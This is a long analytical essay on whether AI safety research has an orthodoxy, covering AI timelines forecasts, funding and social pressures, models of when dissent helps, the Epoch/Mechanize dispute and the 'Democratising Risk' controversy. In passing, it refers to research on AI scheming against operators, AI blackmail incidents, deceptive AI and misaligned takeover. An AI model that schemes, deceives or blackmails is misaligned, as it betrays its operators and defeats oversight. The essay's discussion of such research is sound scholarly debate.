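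*Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that the median forecast on Metaculus, a website where thousands of people post predictions, was 2033 in February 2026. For comparison, it cites an older AI Impacts survey of 1,714 respondents, which had a median of 2047 for roughly human-level AI.

| Source | Event | Median or most likely date | Condition |
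|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | A company would rather lay off its software engineers than give up AI for coding | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) | None stated |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | A company would rather rely on AI researchers than human ones | 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, on Metaculus, February 2026 | AGI | 2033 | None stated |
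| FRI, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) | It happens before 2100 |

Some of the gap comes from these definitions. An AI company could automate its own research in 2027 without having a system that outperforms nearly all lawyers, accountants and translators at a reasonable price, and the panel might take years to agree that the company had such a system. But the definitions can't explain the whole gap. When the AI Futures Project expected autonomous coding in the early 2030s, it expected superintelligence only a few years later. If automated research arrives in 2027 and superintelligence follows as quickly, AGI would arrive perhaps 15 or 20 years before the panel's median.

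Very short timelines are therefore much more typical of one prominent part of AI safety than of experts in general, but they don't look like an orthodoxy. FutureSearch, which tracks individual forecasters' dates, notes that Kokotajlo and Lifland publicly lengthened their timelines during 2025 and shortened them again in early 2026. Both remained among the community's most prominent forecasters throughout. If the community punished people for lengthening their timelines, Kokotajlo would have been an obvious target, because his reputation rested on a scenario with 2027 in its name.

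### Eight weeks of argument

A community might also agree because its members have never talked seriously with people who disagree. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. It recruited 11 people who thought AI was fairly likely to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who thought this very unlikely. The concerned group were experts recommended by people in effective altruism, including staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts.

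For eight weeks the participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. FRI defined an existential catastrophe as either human extinction or a collapse that keeps the world's population below one million, or its annual output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years.

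The median forecast fell from 25% to 20% in the concerned group and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among the sceptics. Not all of this small movement came from persuasion, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts attributed the change to new attention to AI risk from policymakers and the public. The journal *Risk Analysis* later published the results as Rosenberg's *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

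Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so poor understanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. Different expectations about the next few years didn't explain much of it either. The participants looked for cruxes, questions whose answers, usually by 2030, would change people's minds about catastrophe. FRI gives the example of a concerned participant who puts the risk at 25% and considers some event 20% likely. The participant's forecast drops to 6.2% if the event happens and rises to 29.7% if it doesn't. The best crux for bringing the groups closer together was what METR's tests would show, before 2030, about whether AI systems can operate on their own. FRI expected the answer to reduce a gap of 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average.

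The groups agreed much more about the distant future. FRI asked how likely AI was to cause extinction, a very large fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. The median was 40% in the concerned group and 30% among the sceptics, so much of the original gap was about how soon disaster might come and how severe it would be. The sceptics expected AI to take longer to far surpass people, and they thought killing every human would be difficult even for a very advanced system. They were also less inclined to think AI systems would develop dangerous goals and more confident that society would respond well.

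These judgements rested on more general habits of thought. The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived, and it was more willing to trust arguments with several steps. Such habits are hard to change with eight weeks of evidence about AI.

The collaboration counts against the idea that concerned people hold their views only because they haven't seen the objections, but it does not rule out social influence. For both groups, one of the most informative cruxes was whether their own peers would change their minds. FRI thinks this is mostly because such a change would signal important new information, but it could not separate this from a wish to conform. The sceptics were as open to this influence as the concerned group. Many sceptics also regarded their own forecasts as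 worryingly high, and one considered a 1% risk high. Calling someone a sceptic because of their probability estimate can therefore exaggerate how much the two sides disagree about what governments should do.

### How agreement could become orthodoxy

Donors can unintentionally discourage researchers from rejecting their views. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that US federal agencies fund little alignment research and that most organisations in the field rely on donors who worry about advanced AI. Coefficient Giving alone has given more than $205 million to this kind of work since January 2024. It is also the main funder of Transformer, an online publication, which discloses this. A researcher who decides that these donors exaggerate the danger has few other places to apply. The researcher's proposal will seem less important to anyone who thinks the danger is great,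 even a donor who bears no grudge.

Training programmes can produce agreement without punishing anyone. Suppose 100 students are interested in AI and 30 of them think people will probably lose control of it. If a programme attracts 25 of these 30 and only 5 of the other 70, five in six participants will share the view without anyone having changed their mind. Competition for places could add some pressure to conform, since applicants have good reason to think about what their mentors would like to hear. Applications to MATS, a programme that matches early-career researchers with mentors, grew about twentyfold in three years, and it is now almost as hard to get into as Harvard. MATS and ARENA, another programme, also depend on the same small circle of donors.

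Social ties could also make dissent harder. According to Transformer, practically every AI safety researcher in the San Francisco Bay Area has close friends, colleagues or partners who work in the same office or at an AI company. Some researchers live with, date and socialise online only with others from the same circles. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who recently hired for a new team, said it was much easier to take on someone he already knew. A researcher in such a circle who changes his mind about AI risk may worry about losing his friends and housing as well as his salary. But friends can sometimes criticise each other more frankly than strangers can, and Transformer's sources generally thought that people handled their conflicts of interest in good faith.

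When AI safety research is published outside peer review, people who don't share the field's assumptions have less chance to challenge them. Much of the work appears on LessWrong or the more selective AI Alignment Forum. Joining the forum requires "significant trust" from existing members, and professional work on alignment is not enough. Some researchers avoid journals and conferences because they are slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compares to three years elsewhere. But reviewers from other fields might notice errors that the forum's members miss. Transformer quotes researchers who made this complaint about papers on scheming, in which an AI system secretly works against its operators. A small, overlapping group wrote most of these papers, and many of its members expect superintelligence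 soon. The critics fear that this group sees rogue behaviour too readily, much as researchers who taught language to apes in the 1970s read too much into the animals' behaviour.

Deference can produce agreement without any outside pressure. Four of the experts McLean interviewed thought that people in AI safety think too little for themselves. Turner complained of "hero worship" towards a few leading figures, and Ole Jorgensen suspected that many people defer without noticing. If many people copy their timelines from the same three researchers, a hundred matching forecasts contain little more information than three, and the researchers' mistakes spread to everyone who copies them.

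People may also misjudge what the leading figures think. One researcher, from the part of effective altruism that prioritizes the long-term future, remembered a strong feeling in the late 2010s that very short timelines were more likely than not and that every criticism of the classic arguments was weak. He thought people had deferred too much and had often underestimated how uncertain prominent members were. A colleague from the same period remembered no such consensus. He recalled deep disagreements that people had stopped discussing, and months in an office with people whose views he thought badly wrong but never challenged. These are only two memories, and although they conflict, both could be accurate, because a community can look unanimous to its members when dissenters don't speak up.

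Ahmed and colleagues describe AI safety as having an "epistemic culture", meaning shared values and common ways of producing knowledge. They say online forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions reinforce one another. A student might find the subject through a forum, choose a job on the advice of people she met there and later write forecasts that the next student reads. *Contesting AI Safety*, a critical essay published by Tech Policy Press, draws on their work and says this culture drives much of today's research and policymaking. Their account explains how a view can spread, but not whether the view is wrong or whether people are penalized for rejecting it. Most academic fields also train students in their own methods and assumptions.

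Researchers can also face pressure not to raise alarm. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company demanded much less evidence for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. Another former employee said that colleagues avoided some projects because they did not expect permission to publish. A safety researcher at a company may therefore have more incentive to report reassuring results than frightening ones, while a researcher who lives on grants may face the opposite incentive.

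### Has the evidence favoured the concerned?

Geologists agree that continents move, and someone who denies it will struggle to get a grant in geology. Few people would call this an unhealthy orthodoxy, because the evidence is overwhelming. People in AI safety can similarly argue that they agree because they looked at the evidence early, and that events have since proved them right. Forecasts from 2022 partly test this argument.

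That year FRI asked 169 experts and superforecasters about threats to humanity. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examines the 38 questions, out of 172, whose answers are now known. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome for four of these questions, all about AI benchmarks.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
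| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters did so by more. This matters because superforecasters made up most of the sceptical side in the adversarial collaboration. But the four results are not independent, since they all reflect the same unexpectedly fast improvement in language models. Not every expert was worried about catastrophe, so comparing experts with superforecasters is also not quite the same as comparing the worried side with the sceptical side.

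The experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters about climate technology, and less accurate. They expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million and the actual figure was 0.01 million. Experts may tend to expect rapid change in their own subjects, which would explain why they did better on AI and worse on climate. Across all resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did not beat simple rules such as assuming that nothing would change.

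People with very short timelines have also made errors, by predicting faster progress than occurred. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) reported in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that, on the measures they could count, AI had progressed at about 65% of the pace their scenario predicted. They later raised this figure to about 75%. Most of their qualitative predictions were on schedule. By November, METR's estimate implied that AI's effect on the speed of AI research was five months ahead of the scenario, but this is only one quantity and doesn't cancel the earlier shortfall on the others.

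The spring survey is another sign that AI is moving faster than broader panels expect. FRI asked how long a task AI systems would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. Experts and superforecasters gave median forecasts of about three and a half hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with more than seven months of the year left.

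These results are a fairly good defence for people in AI safety who take short timelines seriously, but they are much weaker evidence about whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe. In the 2022 data, FRI found no clear connection between people's accuracy on the resolved questions and their beliefs about long-term risks.

Other forecasts suggest that concern about serious harm extends far beyond AI safety. FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports forecasts of whether an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert put the chance at 62% and the median superforecaster at 70%. But someone can consider such an event likely and still think extinction is almost impossible.

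### How much of an orthodoxy?

AI safety does not have an orthodoxy on timelines. Forecasts vary, prominent people have moved theirs both earlier and later, and recent progress gives them reasons to do so. Misaligned takeover is the most common account of the main risk, but some established researchers openly reject it and still work in the field. The closest thing to an orthodoxy is the more general belief that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, which is widely shared partly because people who reject it seldom apply to the field's funders and training programmes.

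It is less clear that people are penalized for rejecting the belief. Concentrated funding and close friendships could lead to penalties. Some insiders complain of too much deference, but people can defer without fearing a penalty. Neither McLean nor Transformer compared what happens to similar people with different views. A funder could make that comparison by giving reviewers two versions of the same grant proposal, one from an applicant who considers existential risk serious and one from an applicant who doubts it. If the doubter did worse on a project whose value didn't depend on that question, that would be evidence of a penalty.

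## Does a research community gain from dissent in its own ranks?

People who copy the same few forecasters tend to share those forecasters' mistakes, even where nobody is penalized for disagreeing. Economists, philosophers and mathematicians have studied when disagreement helps a group find the truth, and their results support some kinds of dissent much more than others. A 2025 dispute over the forecasting group Epoch AI also shows that even useful dissenters can be hard to work with.

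### What agreement among forecasters is worth

Suppose n people forecast the year in which AI will match human professionals. Each forecast misses the true date by an error with standard deviation s, and any two people's errors have a correlation of r. The correlation is 0 if the errors have nothing to do with each other and 1 if everyone makes the same mistake. The variance of the summed errors is made up of n variances of s² and n(n − 1) covariances of rs². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average forecast:

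s²[(1 − r)/n + r]

Adding forecasters shrinks (1 − r)/n towards zero but does not change the r term that follows it. The table shows how many fully independent forecasters would produce an equally accurate average.

| Correlation | 10 forecasters | 100 forecasters | 1,000 forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

If the forecasting errors of a hundred people have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, their average forecast is about as accurate as the average of two independent forecasters, and adding another 900 people makes almost no difference. At a correlation of 0.1, it is about as accurate as the average of nine. If each person's error has a standard deviation of ten years, the error of the hundred-person average has a standard deviation of 1 year when the errors are independent, 3.3 years at a correlation of 0.1, and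 7.1 years at 0.5.

Nobody can detect the shared error from the forecasts alone. At a correlation of 0.5, the hundred dates would vary around their own average with a standard deviation of about seven years. An observer who assumed they were independent would divide this by the square root of 100 and conclude that the average was accurate to about 0.7 years, when the true figure is about seven. *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* (2024) describes how a research finding can similarly seem robust because many colleagues have confirmed it, even though they all relied on the same assumptions, instruments and data.

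An outsider can improve a group's forecast a lot, but only if the group gives her forecast enough weight. Suppose the hundred forecasters with a correlation of 0.5 add one person whose errors are as large as theirs but unrelated. If all 101 forecasts count equally, the variance falls only from 0.505s² to 0.495s². If hers gets a third of the weight, it falls to 0.34s². Even if her typical error were twice as large as theirs, the best weight for her forecast would be about 11%, or eleven times her equal share. An organisation that hires one dissenter and then takes a majority vote gets almost none of the benefit.

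It is hard to tell how correlated AI forecasters' errors are, because the event they are forecasting happens only once. The four benchmark questions from 2022 offer a small clue. Experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on all four, so even people from quite different backgrounds seem to have shared some errors.

### How a hundred people can copy two

Errors can also become correlated because people sensibly learn from each other. In an information cascade, people ignore their own evidence because of what they have seen others choose. Suppose researchers decide one after another whether a line of research is worth pursuing. Each studies it privately and reaches the right answer 70% of the time. They can see what earlier researchers chose but not why.

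1. Asha goes first and has only her own evidence. It counts against the research, so she rejects it.
2. Ben's evidence also counts against it, so he rejects it too. If his evidence had favoured it, the two findings would have cancelled out, and he would have gone with his own.
3. Chloe can work out what Asha and Ben found. Even if her own evidence favours the research, the count is two to one against, so she rejects it.
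4. Dan realises that Chloe would have rejected it whatever she found, so her choice gives him no new information. He is in the same position as she was, and so is everyone after him.

When people state their views in turn, a hundred of them can agree on the strength of two people's evidence. Suppose each person's evidence is independent and points to the right answer 70% of the time. The chance that the first two are both right is 49%, and the chance that they are both wrong is 9%. If they agree, everyone after them follows. Otherwise the process starts again with the next two. The group therefore settles on the wrong answer 9 times in 58, or about 16% of the time. If all hundred had pooled their evidence and gone with the majority, they would almost never have been wrong.

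Chloe reasons correctly. If her evidence conflicts with the other two, she has a 70% chance of being right by following them. But the people after her would have learned something if she had followed her own evidence, so dissent can help a community even when the dissenter is probably wrong. She could help them just as much, with less risk of being wrong herself, by reporting what she found separately from what she believes after hearing the others.

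People who forecast AI are partly protected from information cascades. A date gives others more information than a yes or no, because they can see a shift from 2035 to 2033. Groups such as the AI Futures Project also publish their reasoning. Cascades are a greater danger in decisions about grants and jobs. A funder who learns that three others rejected an applicant may not know that two of them copied the first.

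### Why someone should work on the less promising idea

Dissent about what to work on can be valuable even if everyone agrees about the facts. The philosopher Philip Kitcher made this point in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990). Suppose ten researchers can choose between two ways of solving a problem. If all ten choose the more promising method, they have a 60% chance of success. If seven choose it, their chance is 55%, and the other three have a 20% chance with the alternative. If the two attempts succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.45 × 0.80 = 64%. The community does better by splitting up, but a researcher who only asks which method is more likely to work will join the larger group. Kitcher noticed that less noble motives can help, since an ambitious scientist may prefer a method with fewer rivals for the credit.

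Zollman (2007), in *The communication structure of epistemic communities*, used a model suggested by two economists to study how a community might lose the better method altogether. Each scientist chooses between a familiar treatment, which works half the time, and a new one, which works either slightly more or slightly less often. Every round, the scientists test whichever treatment they think is better, share the results with the colleagues they are in contact with, and revise their beliefs.

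If the new treatment is better but does badly in its first few trials, and everyone hears about those trials, everyone may switch to the familiar treatment. Nobody then tests the new one, so no evidence can correct the mistake. If each scientist hears from only two colleagues, those results take longer to spread, and someone is more likely to still be testing the new treatment when its results improve. In these simulations, communities with fewer connections were more often right in the end, but they took longer to agree.

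Zollman (2009), in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, found that stubbornness could help a research community in the same way as poor communication, by sustaining disagreement. Scientists with extreme beliefs keep testing a method after a run of bad results. But in a community with both extreme beliefs and little communication, the disagreement never ends. Communities benefit from transient diversity, which is disagreement that lasts long enough for good evidence to arrive and then stops. Smaldino, Moser and colleagues, in *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving*, argue that many apparently unrelated aids to group problem-solving work in this way, including errors in passing on messages and people's reluctance to change their habits.

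The standard historical example is stomach ulcers. After a study in the 1950s failed to find bacteria in the stomach, almost all doctors abandoned the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived it in the 1980s, and they might have had an easier time if some researchers had kept working on it.

We can only guess whether that would have helped Warren and Marshall. A conference that accepted about 90% of submissions rejected their first paper. Later textual analysis of the medical literature suggests that the 1950s study did not play the crucial role the example depends on, so the ulcer case may not show that fast communication did harm.

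*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) finds that sparse communication helps only under certain conditions in the models, and concludes that reducing contact between researchers is poor general advice. If the better treatment is clearly better, or each trial is large, misleading runs of results are rare and well-connected scientists learn faster.

Pressure to conform is more consistently harmful. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018) models scientists who want to agree with their neighbours as well as to be right. They usually choose worse actions than scientists who care only about being right, and many may hold accurate beliefs that they don't act on. A community can therefore keep its members in close contact and still protect dissent, as long as it doesn't penalise disagreement.

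Some experimental evidence suggests that contact narrows people's choices. *Social Connection Induces Cultural Contraction* (2018) describes a field experiment by Boudreau and Lakhani in which 733 programmers competed to develop an algorithm. Those who worked without communicating tried a much wider range of approaches. However, trying more approaches does not necessarily mean finding better ones, and an algorithm is far easier to score than a forecast about 2040.

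### Does diversity beat ability?

Defenders of diversity often cite Lu Hong and Scott Page's 2004 theorem, which the pair summed up as "diversity trumps ability". In their model, a group searches for the best of a finite set of solutions. Each member has a fixed method that starts from one solution and either finds a better one or gets stuck. The members take turns, each starting where the last one stopped, until nobody can improve the result.

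The theorem assumes that everyone agrees about which of two solutions is better, that no single person can find the best solution from every starting point, and that wherever a search gets stuck short of the best solution, someone in the wider population could improve on it. Under these conditions, a large enough group chosen at random from a big enough pool will almost certainly beat an equally large group of the pool's best individuals.

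A very large pool contains many people who search exactly as the single best searcher does, and they fill every place in the group of the best. They all get stuck where she does, so the group does no better than she would alone. The random group does better because it is large enough to include someone who can help at each sticking point.

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, the mathematician Abigail Thompson calls Hong and Page's arguments "fundamentally flawed" and treats them as a misuse of mathematics. More broadly, she argues that a theorem whose conclusion follows almost directly from its assumptions can't guide university admissions or hiring. *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017) defends the theorem and dismisses most of her objections as incorrect, misleading or irrelevant, but accepts that her point about random selection matters. Romaniega (2023) criticises the political theorist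 Hélène Landemore for misstating the theorem when she uses it to argue for democracy.

Even if the theorem is valid, it gives little support to ordinary claims about diversity, because it compares a varied group with copies of one person, a choice few employers face. It also gives no reason to value a dissenter who gets stuck in the same places as everyone else.

### Which assumptions fit AI?

Hong and Page assume that searchers recognise a better solution as soon as someone shows it to them, which forecasters can't do. Ruth, who expects AI to match human professionals by 2029, and Anders, who expects it around 2060, could compare forecasts without either of them seeing which date was better. The assumption fits narrower tasks much better, such as finding an error in a forecasting model or a flaw in a test for deception, because people can usually check such a flaw once a colleague has pointed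 it out.

Zollman's model fits safety research better than it fits timeline forecasting. If every funder gives up on a safety technique after a few failures, nobody produces the evidence that might show it works. But AI companies will keep building and testing systems even if all forecasters agree, so evidence about the pace of progress will keep arriving. Kitcher's argument also fits forecasting less well, because one correct forecast among a hundred is useful only to people who can tell which it is, whereas one team's success with a safety technique can help everyone.

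The formula for correlated errors applies most directly to forecasts, because it doesn't require anyone to recognise the right answer. It also leads to the clearest advice, which is to look for people who rely on different evidence and give them extra weight. Its main practical weakness is that nobody knows how large each person's errors are or how strongly those errors are correlated.

### The price of dissent

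Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, warn that the mechanisms that preserve diversity can also do harm by delaying agreement on theories that work. How much this delay matters in AI safety depends on the timelines that people disagree about. If AI companies can automate their research in 2027, reaching the right answer in 2032 is too late, but if they can't do so until the 2050s, the community has time for many more years of argument. People with short timelines therefore have a reason to end the debate early, which will make their mistake harder to find if they are wrong.

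A community can also waste effort on views that it has good reason to reject. Researchers grow tired of explaining why it may not be possible to simply unplug a dangerous system. Asking newcomers to read the standard arguments first would save time, but newcomers who have all read the same books are more likely to make the same mistakes. Some dissenters also have money at stake. One participant in the Epoch dispute worried that optimists about AI can easily find lucrative work that depends on their not changing their minds. Because salaries in AI safety can create the opposite incentive, a financial stake is a reason to check someone's argument rather than ignore it.

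### Three departures from Epoch AI

Epoch AI collects data on AI progress and forecasts where it is heading. Open Philanthropy had given it about $9 million, by one forum commenter's count. In April 2025 three Epoch staff, Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, left to found Mechanize. Besiroglu had been Epoch's associate director since its launch. Mechanize announced that it would build simulated workplaces, tests and training data to make possible "the full automation of the economy". Epoch publicly wished the founders well, which some people took as an endorsement.

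Critics quickly objected to the new company. Chris Leong called it a "massive burning of the commons" on the Effective Altruism Forum. A campaigner for a pause in AI development called Barnett a "sellout and traitor". Another critic accused Barnett of taking money meant for AI safety and using the results to speed up AI, though the critic later corrected his description of what the funders had wanted.

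Barnett denied this, saying that he had never taken funds earmarked for slowing AI, that Mechanize had separate funding, and that it did not plan to make meaningful use of tools or data from his earlier jobs. Leong thought the word "meaningful" left the denial unclear, but he also asked readers not to downvote Barnett's comments until they were hidden. Nobody in the exchange produced evidence that the founders had misused anything. Others pointed out that Barnett could hardly have betrayed a cause he had never supported, since he had argued publicly against slowing AI for more than two years.

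Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, stayed. He said he had helped start Epoch to gather evidence about AI and its risks, and had become more sceptical of those risks as he learned more. He supported faster development on balance, feared concentrated power more than a violent takeover, and said his staff held a variety of views. He also pointed out that *AI 2027*, which he disagrees with, relies heavily on Epoch's work. This is an example of what a community can gain from dissenters, since people with very short timelines built their case partly on data from people who doubted them.

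But a dissenting group can become conformist too. One admirer praised Epoch's distinctive culture of long timelines, optimism about alignment and concern about overregulation. Another commenter recalled that when he mentioned short timelines to someone at Epoch, the response was closer to disgust than curiosity, though a member of the group disputed that description. If Epoch's staff share the same assumptions, they add variety to the field, but each extra forecaster at Epoch adds little more.

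### Should an organisation hire people who share its mission?

Leong thought forecasting groups needed a variety of views to counter bias, so he did not want them to hire only believers. But he argued that people will speak freely to such a group only if they trust its staff not to use what they learn to profit from speeding AI up. If staff do this, their colleagues lose that trust, and funders have less reason to support the next group that hires sceptics. He also thought employers should consider what people will do after they leave, because a job gives them skills, contacts and a reputation. He would make an exception for someone honest, wise and responsible, even if they held the opposite views.

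An Epoch employee replied that this attitude was "a recipe for creating an intellectual bubble". The employee wrote that people will naturally use what they have learned for the purposes they think best, and that AI safety would be worse off if it relied only on forecasts from committed advocates. Leong answered that he was talking about whom to fund, and that everyone should still listen to the best forecasters whatever their views. But if sceptics can't get funding, there will be fewer sceptical forecasts to listen to.

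Another commenter argued that an employer can't both hire people with diverse views and make sure that none of them later speeds AI up. That is slightly too strong, because an employer could, without much worry, hire someone who expects advanced AI to take decades and still thinks it dangerous. But people who think the danger is small are the most likely to see faster progress as good, so screening out people who might later speed AI up would remove much of the disagreement about risk.

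The loss of accuracy could be large. If screening raised the correlation between ten forecasters' errors from 0.1 to 0.5, the variance of their average error would nearly triple, from 0.19 to 0.55 times that of a single forecaster. These numbers are invented, and a loss of accuracy is hard to weigh against the harm a company such as Mechanize might do.

Some participants wanted a professional norm like those that bind doctors and lawyers. A narrow rule against disclosing confidential information is easy to defend, but it probably would not have prevented Mechanize, since its founders seem to have relied mostly on their general understanding of AI. A broader rule against using one's experience in ways a former employer dislikes would also bind people who leave OpenAI because they think it is reckless and then campaign against it. The Epoch employee has the better argument when the organisation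 is a forecasting group, whose main value is varied judgement, but Leong's case is stronger for an organisation whose staff learn secrets that could do serious damage.

### Disagreement about facts and about aims

The Mechanize founders' dissent was largely about facts. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) criticise a book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone. The book cites blackmail and antisemitic outbursts by AI systems as signs of alien motives, but Barnett and colleagues reply that humans behave this way too. The book also compares AI training with evolution, which gave people desires that nobody could have predicted. Barnett and colleagues answer that evolution can change only genes, whereas training adjusts every connection in an artificial network and so controls the result much more closely. They also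 expect AI to pass through many stages between harmless and unstoppable, which would give people time to notice and fix problems.

Critics replied that some dangers will not appear until systems are highly capable, so a lack of direct evidence today is not very reassuring. One also noted that human-like motives would be dangerous enough in something far more powerful than any human. Evidence can at least narrow these disagreements, and an organisation that wants accurate forecasts should want people on both sides.

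More evidence won't settle a disagreement between people who agree about the facts but have different aims. Barnett's main argument for speeding AI up is that it will bring medical and economic benefits to people alive today without predictably causing long-term harm that outweighs them. Suppose two people agree that faster progress would save 2% of those now alive and raise the chance of extinction by one percentage point. Someone who counts only the living will favour speed, because it saves twice as many of them as it kills in expectation. Someone who also counts future generations, and expects them to be a hundred times as numerous, will strongly oppose it.

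A forecasting group gains less from dissent about values than from dissent about facts, and may find it harder to live with. *Beware frictions from altruistic value differences* defends vigorous debate about values but warns that people who want to help others in different ways should expect serious difficulties handling their differences. The two kinds of dissent are hard to separate in practice because people tend to believe factual claims that suit their aims. A colleague with different aims may be the only person with a motive to check a convenient assumption.

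### Value alignment and "Democratising Risk"

In 2020, after five years in effective altruism, Carla Zoe Cremer made a more general objection to hiring people because they agree. People in the movement often praised colleagues as "value-aligned", but she could find no clear definition of the term, which seemed to mean some mixture of shared values, methods, habits and priorities. She accepted that such colleagues work together smoothly, but worried that they also share blind spots. She thought a movement trying to act for all of humanity needs people who will notice its mistakes.

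She described how the problem could reinforce itself. Leaders fund people who think like them, and some of those people become leaders. Because the movement prizes intelligence, members who question a leader's decision risk seeming not to understand it. Small criticisms remain welcome, which reassures everyone that the movement is open, but deeper ones become harder to make.

Cremer's best numbers concern moral philosophy. In a 2019 survey, 81% of effective altruists favoured consequentialism, the view that only outcomes make actions right or wrong, compared with 23% of professional philosophers in a separate survey. Cremer acknowledged that the effective altruists might be correct. People who already hold this view may also be more likely to join the movement. The figures show agreement about values, which is weak evidence of agreement about facts. Cremer also said that much of her case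 rested on personal experience.

Cremer tested the effective altruism movement's openness to dissent in 2021, when she and Kemp published *Democratising Risk*. They argue that existing ways of studying existential risk are not fit for purpose and might even increase the danger. They criticise what they call the techno-utopian approach, in which a good future depends on advanced technology, and they want a more diverse field and more democratic decisions about risk. In *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023), Cremer recalls that disagreeing with the movement's core assumptions had become "rather exhausting".

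The accompanying forum post, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, describes how the paper went through 28 versions and more than 20 reviewers, about half of them chosen because they were likely to disagree. Cremer and Kemp say they lost friends, collaborators and mentors over it. Some senior scholars tried to stop them from publishing, largely for fear that funders such as Open Philanthropy would take offence. Cremer and Kemp did not know whether that fear was justified.

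Funders responded in public within days. William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, apologized and offered to help fund detailed criticism. Another grantmaker wrote that the paper would not count against anyone in his funding decisions, and someone from Open Philanthropy said that whoever had predicted the organization would be angry did not speak for it. These promises are encouraging, but they came after the paper had attracted attention, so they can't show what would have happened to a less prominent critic.

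Other readers thought the paper was simply weak. One complained that it covered too much, asserted more than it argued and ignored the case for differential technological development (speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones). Another thought it treated Bostrom's work unfairly. Cremer and Kemp replied that they were listing open questions rather than settling them, and that reviewers demanded far more proof from them than from authors with orthodox views.

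Both complaints could be true, which makes penalties hard to identify. A funder may properly reject bad work, but one who disagrees with a paper is also more likely to think it bad. Some commenters suggested having more funders, so that one person's judgement would matter less. The clearest harm in this case came from fear of a penalty, whether or not any funder would have imposed one. People thanked Cremer and Kemp privately and asked not to be named, much like the scientists in the conformity models who believe one thing and do another.

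### Paying people to disagree

Funders have also offered money for criticism. *The Strange Shortage of Moral Optimizers*, an essay on critics of effective altruism, mentions a $100,000 incentive for criticism of the movement and its priorities. Its author has the impression that people in the movement welcome good-faith critics who show them how to pursue their own goals better. Such incentives may do less for someone who rejects those goals.

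Two contests concerned AI directly. In September 2022 the Future Fund, financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that substantially changed its probability estimates about advanced AI. FTX and the fund both collapsed that November. Open Philanthropy held a smaller contest in 2023 and divided $225,000 among six essays. One winner argued that AI systems were less than 1% likely to become deceptive by default, and another argued that there was no sign in interest rates that investors expected transformative AI soon.

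These prizes drew funders' attention to contrary arguments, but it is unclear whether they changed any grants. A contest also pays for a finished essay, whereas serious dissent can take years of data collection. In that respect, Open Philanthropy did more for dissent through its grants to Epoch, which funded several sceptics' work on evidence that both sides still use.

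## Does attention to existential risk crowd out work on present harms?

Open Philanthropy's prizes and its grants to Epoch paid for arguments about existential risk, some of them sceptical. Many AI ethics researchers object to the topic itself, saying that talk of extinction takes attention and money away from people whom AI systems already harm. There is little evidence on whether it does, though both sides tend to be confident.

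### The distraction claim

Alex Hanna, director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and the linguist Emily Bender argue in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* that attention to existential risk crowds out work on present harms. They list wrongful arrests, surveillance, deepfake pornography, wage theft by management software, and discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care. In their view, company laboratories publish unreliable research that makes AI look intelligent, people who fear an AI takeover cite it, and regulators turn to imaginary dangers. Bender told the BBC in May 2026 that AI companies' warnings distract people from environmental destruction and exploited workers, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

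Other critics emphasise that research funding and attention are limited, a point Sætra and Danaher (2023) cite from Mark Riedl in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* applies the claim to poorer countries, arguing that the fears of the wealthy attract investment into the digital economy while people in those countries bear the damage.

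The crowding-out claim is strongest without any accusation of bad faith. Parliamentary time and front-page space are limited. People also take cues from each other about what deserves attention, so a whole society can fix on one subject. Even sincere warnings about a real danger could therefore leave less help for a woman who has lost her benefits because of faulty software.

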